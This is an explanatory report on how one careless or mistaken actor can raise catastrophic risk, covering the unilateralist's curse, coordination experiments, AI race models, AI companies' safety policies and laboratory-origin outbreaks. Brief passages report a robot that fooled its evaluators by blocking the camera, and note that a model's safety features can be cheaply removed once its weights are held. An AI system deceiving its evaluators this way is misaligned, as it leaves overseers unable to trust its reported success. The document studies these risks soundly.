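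Incentives can also favor caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work) or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider losing control of the AI bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each has an interest in pausing, and there is no prisoner's dilemma. In other cases, the state that is ahead pauses while the one behind races, because the one behind sees a small chance of overtaking and does not fear a catastrophe enough to pause. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on how bad they *think* a catastrophe would be, and may misjudge it.

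### Mistaken beliefs

An actor can endanger the world even if it cares about everyone's losses as much as its own. Suppose the country in the earlier example cares about the full $20 trillion but believes it is adding only 0.005% to the risk, when the actual figure is 0.1%. It expects a cost of $1 billion to the world and a gain of $2 billion, so it goes ahead. A fine equal to the damage it expects to cause would not stop it either.

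Such mistakes are easy to make with AI. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the people evaluating it into thinking it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues also worry about safety methods that work well on current systems but not on more capable ones. Success with current systems could make developers and governments too confident about later ones.

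Fear of a catastrophe can also make an actor hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which each competitor has a view about how safe it and its rival are. If a competitor believes it is the safer one, then the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to reach AGI first. Both rivals can reason this way, even though at least one of them must be wrong about being safer.

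### The unilateralist's curse

In these examples somebody has poor evidence or thinks too highly of himself. But a group can also go wrong when its members are all unbiased and want what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each carry out solar geoengineering. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for somebody to go ahead too often when any one of many actors can take a step alone.

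In their model, N actors each estimate the value of the same project. Its true value to the world is V\*, and each actor's estimate is V\* plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact harmful, so that V\* is negative, the chance that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V\*)

where F(x) is the probability that an actor's error is no greater than x. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the N actors goes ahead is

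P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of twenty actors has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance P that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five actors it would be 23%, and with a hundred it would be over 99%. For twenty actors to be as safe as one, each would have to lower its chance of error from 5% to about 0.26%. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate an example in which the harm is as large as the typical error in an estimate. Each actor then has a 16% chance of going ahead, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

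One historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. He reportedly thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. One person's decision was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The formula for P is the same as the one for independent accidents, but applied to errors of judgment, so it assumes that the actors err independently. If all twenty instead relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to make the same error. If their errors always coincided, the chance that anyone went ahead would remain 5%.

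The curse differs from a weakest-link good in who causes the harm. On the island, neighbours can identify the owner of the lowest dyke, and it will still be the lowest next year unless he builds it up. In the model of the curse, all the actors have the same motives and are equally good at judging, so inspecting the group in advance would not reveal which one will go ahead. It is the one that happens to overestimate the project most, and next time it will probably be a different one. Group size also matters in this model even when everyone is alike, whereas adding identical people makes no difference in Varian's weakest-link model.

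The same problem arises when any actor can block something good. If a treaty takes effect only once every government has ratified it, the government that most underestimates the treaty's value can block it.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people trying to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group no longer acts too often (or, in the case of a treaty, too seldom).

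Actors can reduce the risk of acting on an overestimate by sharing evidence and talking. If that is impossible, each actor should require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting, because its decision matters only if all the others have decided against the project. In an example where the typical error in these estimates is 1 and projects are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

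Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. Deferring to national law helps less with global risks, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

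The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse applies to actors who follow their own first impressions. Suppose fifteen people are deciding whether to publish a paper that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If they all follow their impressions, there is a 99% chance that someone publishes. If each allows for the possibility of being the only one in favour, the chance is about 43% by the post's formulas, and it stays close to that however many people there are. A majority vote would get it wrong less than 2% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors had already made the same point about rational actors, but they doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning. Even if people could, a 43% chance is far too high when the result could be a catastrophe, so the case for deciding together is still strong.

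Other critics say that society has already dealt with much of the problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later stages of testing are designed to catch them. International negotiations also make it unlikely that a single city would start to cool the planet over everyone else's objections. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, for poorly regulated activities and for new technologies. He expects all three conditions to apply to future AI, and he criticises flu researchers for citing safety reviews designed for ordinary research to defend work on more dangerous viruses.

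In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein (2020) objects that acting alone has usually been good for the world. His examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do.

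In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They replied that history may remember the successes of such defiance better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, which is weaker in science today. They also worried that conformity could help groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that any member could break up by leaving.

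Hornbein's examples are a good reason not to apply the principle to everything, but they are much weaker evidence about projects that could kill most of humanity, because the world couldn't learn from such a mistake and try again. Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, though he thinks people acting for the common good cause little of the danger there.

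### The wish to do harm

The principle of conformity does not help against people who want a catastrophe. Their own losses may not deter them, and evidence that a project is dangerous makes it more attractive to them. The risk they create depends on how many people can cause a catastrophe and what share of those people would do it.

Suppose one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 0.1%. With a million people the chance is 63%, and with ten million at least one is almost certainly willing. If only one person in two million were willing, the chance with ten million people would still be over 99%.

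The danger from the one person in a million who is willing to cause a catastrophe would be the same even if everyone else became kinder and more careful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo showed that such people exist when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Halving the share of people who are willing reduces the risk about as much as halving the number who are able. But cheaper technology can multiply the number who are able by thousands within a few years, and it is hard to imagine anything reducing the share who are willing by as much.

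The number of people able to misuse an AI system depends on who controls it. Guest and colleagues noted in 2023 that training the most capable systems required tens of millions of dollars and a lot of expertise, but that anyone with a language model's trained parameters could remove most of its safety features for a few hundred dollars. They therefore recommend protecting the parameters of the most powerful models from theft and considering limits on publishing them.

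They also point out that progress on alignment can help a malicious developer. If his AI system reliably does what he wants, he runs less risk of an accident and can do more damage on purpose. The same research might let a well-meaning but poorly funded developer build a safe system, so whether sharing it makes the world safer depends on whether the recipient was dangerous because of malice or lack of money.

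## Does one careless actor make the others less careful?

A careless actor adds its own risk and may also give the others a reason to lower their standards. In the earlier example of ten actors, the tenth ran a 5% risk each year and the other nine ran 0.1% each, for a total of 5.85%. If the nine relaxed their precautions until each ran a 1% risk, the total would rise to 13.2%. The tenth actor would then have added more risk by influencing the others than through its own accidents.

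### When somebody else may cause the same disaster

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). One of their examples is an airline that checks its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The more likely such a bomb is, the less the airline gains from checking its own bags.

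Suppose an actor gives up 0.8 to remove a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. Taking care reduces its expected loss by 1, so care is worthwhile. Suppose another actor then has a 40% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The loss can happen only once, so the first actor's care makes a difference only in the 60% of cases in which the other actor does not cause it. The expected benefit of care falls to 0.6, less than the 0.8 it gives up, so care is no longer worthwhile.

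In general, an actor that considers only its own interests takes care when

c < p × L × (1 − q)

where c is the cost of care, p is the risk that care removes, L is the actor's loss in a catastrophe, and q is the chance that somebody else causes the catastrophe anyway.

The last factor has little effect unless the other actor's risk, q, is large. If q were 5% instead of 40%, care would save 0.95. In this example, care saves less than its cost of 0.8 only when q exceeds 20%. An actor that counted everyone's losses would be even harder to discourage. If the catastrophe cost the world 2,000, care would save 12 even with q at 40%.

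A small yearly risk can be more discouraging if it never goes away, because it shortens the future that care protects. Suppose a country discounts future income by 2% a year, would lose all later income in a catastrophe, and could remove a hazard of 0.001 a year by taking care. The largest share of its income that it would spend on this is

own hazard ÷ (discount rate + others' hazard + own hazard)

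That share is 4.8% when there is no other danger. If a neighbour adds a hazard of 0.05 a year, it falls to 1.4%, so the neighbour's carelessness cuts the country's willingness to pay for its own safety by about 70%.

Many slightly careless actors can have the same effect as one very careless actor. Suppose there are 24 actors like the one in the first example, each of which adds a 1% risk if it takes no care. If the other 23 are careful, taking care saves an actor 1, which is more than it costs, so the actor takes care too. If the other 23 are all careless, there is only a 79.4% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. Taking care then saves only 0.794, slightly less than it costs, so the actor takes no care either. It is therefore an equilibrium for all 24 to take care, and also for none of them to.

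If one of the 24 careless actors became careful, care would save each of the rest 0.802, so they would all have a reason to follow. With 40 careless actors, 17 would have to become careful before the rest wanted to. Carelessness spreads much less easily. One careless actor among 23 careful ones reduces the saving from care only to 0.99, so the others stay careful.

### Effort in the laboratory

On Hirshleifer's island of Anarchia, one low dyke gives the other owners no reason to build higher, because any height above the lowest dyke is worthless. Experimenters have paid people to play a similar game to see how they behave. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known of these experiments.

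Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University played in groups of 14 to 16 and could not communicate. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in cents,

60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose an effort of 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. After each round the students usually learned the group's lowest effort and nothing else about the others' choices.

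The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them had reached the lowest level of effort. In every group, it was the most common choice in the tenth round. Yet nobody could gain from another student's low effort, and all of them would have earned nearly twice as much if everyone had chosen the highest level.

The experimenters then made effort free. In the first round, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters brought the original cost back, 84% of the students were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

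The size of the group helps explain the collapse. Suppose a student thinks that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1. Choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the student needs to be just over 50% confident in that person, but with 15 others who choose independently, the student needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them. A student can therefore drop to low effort even while thinking that each of the others will probably choose 7.

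Van Huyck and his co-authors also had students play in pairs. Crawford observes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in a small group but not in a large one. He adds that students who kept the same partner seemed to use their choices to influence their partner's later choices, while students in the other versions of the game apparently did not. Myung and Romero (2013) report that in later experiments, coordination typically became harder as groups grew or as effort became more expensive.

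The order of play also matters, as Varian's argument about owners who build one after another suggests. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, subjects behaved much as theory predicts when they moved in turn, but made only partial progress towards the best outcome when they all chose at once.

These experiments show that a few low contributions can lead others to contribute less, even when no one's interests conflict. But the experiments use the strict weakest-link rule. If accidents are independent, a laboratory that keeps its standards high still reduces the world's risk when another lets its standards slip, so it has less reason to lower its own than it would under that rule.

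The students also had much less at stake than a government or a company does. A two-hour session could pay between about $6 and $35, and anyone who lost money in one round could try something else in the next. Governments could do better than the students because they can talk to each other, inspect each other's laboratories and punish those who break agreements. But they may also profit from being less careful than their rivals, which the students could not.

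### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, exposed people to that temptation. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company in a race to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took the player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The leader at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

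The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser faced no such risk.

The rules make a little carelessness very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both players always move safely. Each earns 9 points along the way and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. If one player instead makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and earns 110.4 points if there is no setback. Even with the maximum risk at 90%, one unsafe move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if both players always move unsafely, each can expect only about 7.

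Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The clearest pattern, from an analysis that was not planned in advance, was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. If a player was level with the rival and had just moved safely, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

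Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind made people act less safely is weaker than the evidence that they copied each other. The effect of race position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

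Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that a player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so the link between one player's unsafe move and the other's may not be causal. They also note that the danger in their game was private. In a global catastrophe, the loser of the race would suffer too, and people might respond differently to that. Still, the experiment is some direct evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors.

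### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The table shows how often the models and the human participants chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
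| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano and people have almost identical averages but different patterns of play. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Each model tended to use a much narrower range. Claude Opus 5, for instance, used only two, and in each of them both players began with safe moves.

The AI models also responded to different features of the race, so a careless opponent would affect them quite differently. A statistical model used five facts about the race to predict each player's next move. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive influence for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk of a setback mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

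Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and it chose unsafe moves 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

A model may make a plausible move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven in the comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic. The differences between models are therefore poor evidence of which would be careful with a real technology,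 and even weaker evidence about the companies that make them.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Theoretical models of AI races can include a danger that everyone shares. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

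Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, and a team can easily make up the difference by taking fewer safety precautions.

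Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this formula gives a number above 1. More rivals, more enmity and smaller differences in skill all make the teams less safe.

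Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know everyone's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. The second team therefore makes the leader less careful just by being close behind. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 0.1 gives only 10%.

The table applies their formulas to a race in which μ is 1. It shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

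| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

These teams all have the same values and would all be completely safe if they had no rivals. The danger comes from how they respond to each other, so replacing the least careful team with a typical one would not help. Reducing the number of teams usually would, but when each team knows only its own capability, having more teams can be safer. Weak teams take the most risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

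The teams in this model are more careful when a disaster would be worse. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing the race compared with how much it minds a disaster. If a disaster becomes twice as bad compared with the team's own success, and losing the race stays as bad as before, e halves. In the table, that would reduce the chance of disaster for two teams with unknown capabilities from 50% to zero.

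### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan of Macquarie University, reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model, two competitors race to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the slower competitor gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

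Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each competitor 1,000. Leading is better than following if a safe AGI is worth more than about 11, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than about 122. If it is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100. Each competitor would rather lose 65 than 100, so they race, even though both would lose nothing if neither deployed.

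Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 11 to 122, the "suicide region". Doubling the damage from the catastrophe widens the region, which then runs from 11 to 233. The larger the catastrophe, the more often the competitors deploy something they expect to leave them worse off.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its rival also refrains. The harm from nuclear war therefore counts only against striking, so it doesn't cancel out when the country compares striking with waiting. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a competitor, because the other one will deploy.

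The result depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose instead that a competitor who waits believes there is a probability w that its rival will deploy anyway, and that otherwise nobody will. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better only when

πV − I > (1 − w) × (1 − π)D

The cost of the catastrophe drops out of this condition only if w is 1. With the same numbers as before and an AGI worth 50, a competitor deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe would cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold rises to 82.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a competitor that thinks its rival might hold back.

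A careless actor can do great damage in this situation even if it never deploys anything. If the others become almost certain that it will deploy, the size of the catastrophe no longer gives them a reason to hold back. A false reputation for recklessness would have the same effect.

Tan recognises that the timing of the choice matters, and contrasts his results with those of Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their 2025 model, two players choose whether to cooperate before a race begins, and safe development can be a stable outcome if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that neither competitor expects the other to stop.

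### When danger makes rivals slow down

In the models discussed so far, nobody can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this. In its model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

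Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare firms that always race with firms that pace. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety slows down while its rival catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does.

Suppose that development at full speed makes a firm's own profits grow at 20% a year and reduces its rival's at 10% a year, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10% a year. If both pace, they grow at 5%. Racing is therefore worth an extra 5 percentage points of growth to each firm, which it has to weigh against the hazard. If the hazard beyond the safe point is constant, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

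| Yearly hazard | Can both firms pace? | Can both firms race? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | No | Yes |
| From 0.05 to 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.10 | Yes | No |

Here "can" means that the behaviour is an equilibrium.

In the middle row, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. If its rival is sure to race, a firm that slows down gives up 10 points of growth for only a temporary reduction in danger, because the rival soon overtakes it and goes beyond the safe point. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the beginning, and this small difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

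If the hazard is moderate, one careless firm can therefore make a careful one race. Two firms that would pace with each other will both race if one of them commits to racing. At a high hazard, constant racing is not the best reply even to a firm that always races, because a leader does better to hold the frontier at the safe point for a while, although this only delays the danger if the rival never slows down.

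These thresholds are high from the world's point of view. In the example, two profit-seeking firms cannot sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.04 a year, although that hazard would give a 33% chance of disaster within ten years. Doubling the effects of development on profits would double the thresholds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

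How far capabilities have already advanced also matters. Firms past the safe point have to pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard while they wait. Suppose the hazard is 0.06 a year and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that two equally advanced firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about 11 months. If safety needed longer than that, both would keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the safe point.

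Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between when a firm develops a model and when it releases it publicly. A firm that secretly races can build a lead during this delay, before its rival notices and responds. With the same numbers, pacing survives a delay of up to about two years if the hazard is 0.06, but only about one year if it is 0.055. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper threshold, and it fails even with instant detection if the hazard is below the lower one.

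### Why the models disagree

Danger makes competitors more careful in some of the three models but not in others. The catastrophe harms every competitor in all three, so that harm alone cannot explain the difference, but the models also differ in what an actor achieves by being careful.

| | What happens if one actor is more careful | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | It is less likely to win, but safer if it does | More care |
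| Tan | Its rival deploys, at the same risk to everyone | No more care |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The risk may fall, and its rival may slow down too | More willingness to slow down |

The models also have opposite implications for openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information is dangerous because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions once and for all. Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm can keep watching the other and respond if it speeds up. More openness is therefore most likely to help where rivals have an arrangement to uphold, and may do harm where they only learn how close the race is.

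Which model is most realistic depends on how large an advantage the winner would gain and whether competitors can change course. Tan's assumptions suit a final race to a technology that leaves the loser with nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions suit a longer period in which companies release one AI model after another and can see roughly how their rivals are doing. But their analysis includes only two firms. A third firm that was indifferent to the danger would give the other two the same problem as a rival that always races.

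### What the companies say

AI companies have used similar arguments to explain their own policies. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy that a developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers "with the weakest protections" would then set the pace. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

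Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 pointed out that some precautions do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It added that the company's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same.

An obvious criticism is that such clauses let each company excuse weaker precautions by pointing to a less careful rival, real or imagined, so that the industry's standard drifts down towards that of the least careful developer. The company that wants to relax its precautions also decides whether its rival's precautions are comparable.

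The strength of this criticism depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a careless company's AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and a careful company's has a 0.5% chance. The combined risk is 2.49%. If the careful company lowers its standards to match, the combined risk rises to 3.96%, so its earlier precautions were reducing the risk. One company's stronger safeguards may achieve little against deliberate misuse, because criminals who can choose freely between two equally capable models will use the one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it would still be more protective than its rival makes sense for misuse, but it is not enough to stop the risk of accidents from rising.

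The companies reply that a careful developer that falls behind loses influence over how others develop AI. In the example, the risk would fall from 2.49% to 2% if the careful company withdrew and nothing else changed. Staying in the race therefore makes the world safer only if it reduces the rival's risk by at least about half a percentage point, perhaps by sharing safety research or showing customers that a safer product is possible. The reply is stronger if only the first company to succeed matters, since a win for the careful company would then replace a 2% risk with a 0.5% risk. But a company has an obvious interest in believing that its participation makes the world safer.

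In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh describe his proposal as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies' profits.

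The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed, without waiting for others, to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which was one of Amodei's proposals. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down while rivals continue, so the promise is little evidence of whether either company would slow down.

A firm whose policy depends on what its rivals do can encourage them to show restraint, as well as excuse its own lack of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is moderate and progress becomes visible only after a delay, each firm paces because it expects that racing would lead its rival to race too. If one firm promised to pace whatever happened, its rival would lose that reason to pace. But a firm that copies its rival also needs to begin with restraint. In the theoretical part of their study,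 Fernández Domingos and Han include players who always copy their rival's previous move. If two such players make the same first move, safe or unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race.

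## How well do engineered pandemics fit the argument?

A man-made pandemic could begin with a research laboratory accident, a state weapons programme, or an attack by a group or an individual. The least careful actor differs in each case, and some are much more able than others to harm the whole world.

*Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the results of a forecasting tournament. Subject experts and experienced forecasters gave median estimates of between 4% and 10% for the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Their estimates for human extinction from a biological event ranged from 0.002% to 1%. Ord's figure of 3.3%, which Ohl used, is above that range, but it also covers catastrophes that would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. 80,000 Hours warns that there is little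 evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades.

On these estimates, an engineered pandemic is much more likely to cause a worldwide disaster than to end humanity. A worldwide disaster is enough to satisfy the argument's first premise, that the harm reaches everyone wherever it starts.

### The influenza outbreak of 1977

An accident may already have caused one pandemic. The H1N1 type of influenza stopped circulating among people in 1957. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-east China, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people in their early twenties or younger, who had never been exposed to it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the illness was mild in the young, most excess deaths were among older people, and estimates of the worldwide death toll vary widely.

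Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, but the genes of the 1977 virus were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that somebody had stored the virus, and that it most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators* adds that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical of viruses weakened for live vaccines.

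There is also circumstantial evidence. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain. They had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to develop and test such vaccines. The old virus appeared about a year later.

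Others are more cautious. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* rejects the idea that the virus had lain dormant in nature, but says that nobody has confirmed the theories of a laboratory origin. The genetic evidence makes the outbreak hard to explain unless the virus had been stored in a freezer, but it doesn't show who stored it or whether it got out through an accident or a vaccine trial. The small genetic differences from the 1950 strains suggest a release about a year before doctors first noticed the virus, so the outbreak may not have started in China.

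If people did release the virus, the case fits much of the argument. One actor's mistake affected the whole world, and the precautions at every other laboratory did nothing to prevent it. But almost fifty years later, nobody knows who that actor was, so nobody could have known in advance whom to give money for better equipment or threaten with a fine. If the source was a vaccine trial, the people responsible were also trying to protect the public, and they were more mistaken than negligent.

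A mistake in 2005 shows how one actor can create a risk in many places at once. A supplier accidentally sent samples containing H2N2 influenza to laboratories in 18 countries, as part of a test of their skills. That type had stopped circulating in 1968, so younger people had no immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples. If the virus had escaped from one of them, the immediate cause would have been that laboratory's handling. But all the laboratories faced this risk because of the supplier's original error, so their risks were not independent.

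### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax into the air. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that the plant was preparing anthrax for missiles, and that the release followed a misunderstanding about a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. About 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that these locations formed a line downwind of the plant.

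The actor responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak was extremely careless, but the harm stayed roughly within the area the spores reached because anthrax does not pass from person to person. Sverdlovsk therefore fails the argument's first premise, regardless of how careful anyone was.

A contagious pathogen can also fail to spread. In 1978, a year after smallpox had disappeared from nature, a leak from a British laboratory caused the last known death from smallpox, but the disease did not return.

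A laboratory's hazard therefore depends on more than how often something escapes:

hazard = escapes per year × chance that an escape starts a pandemic

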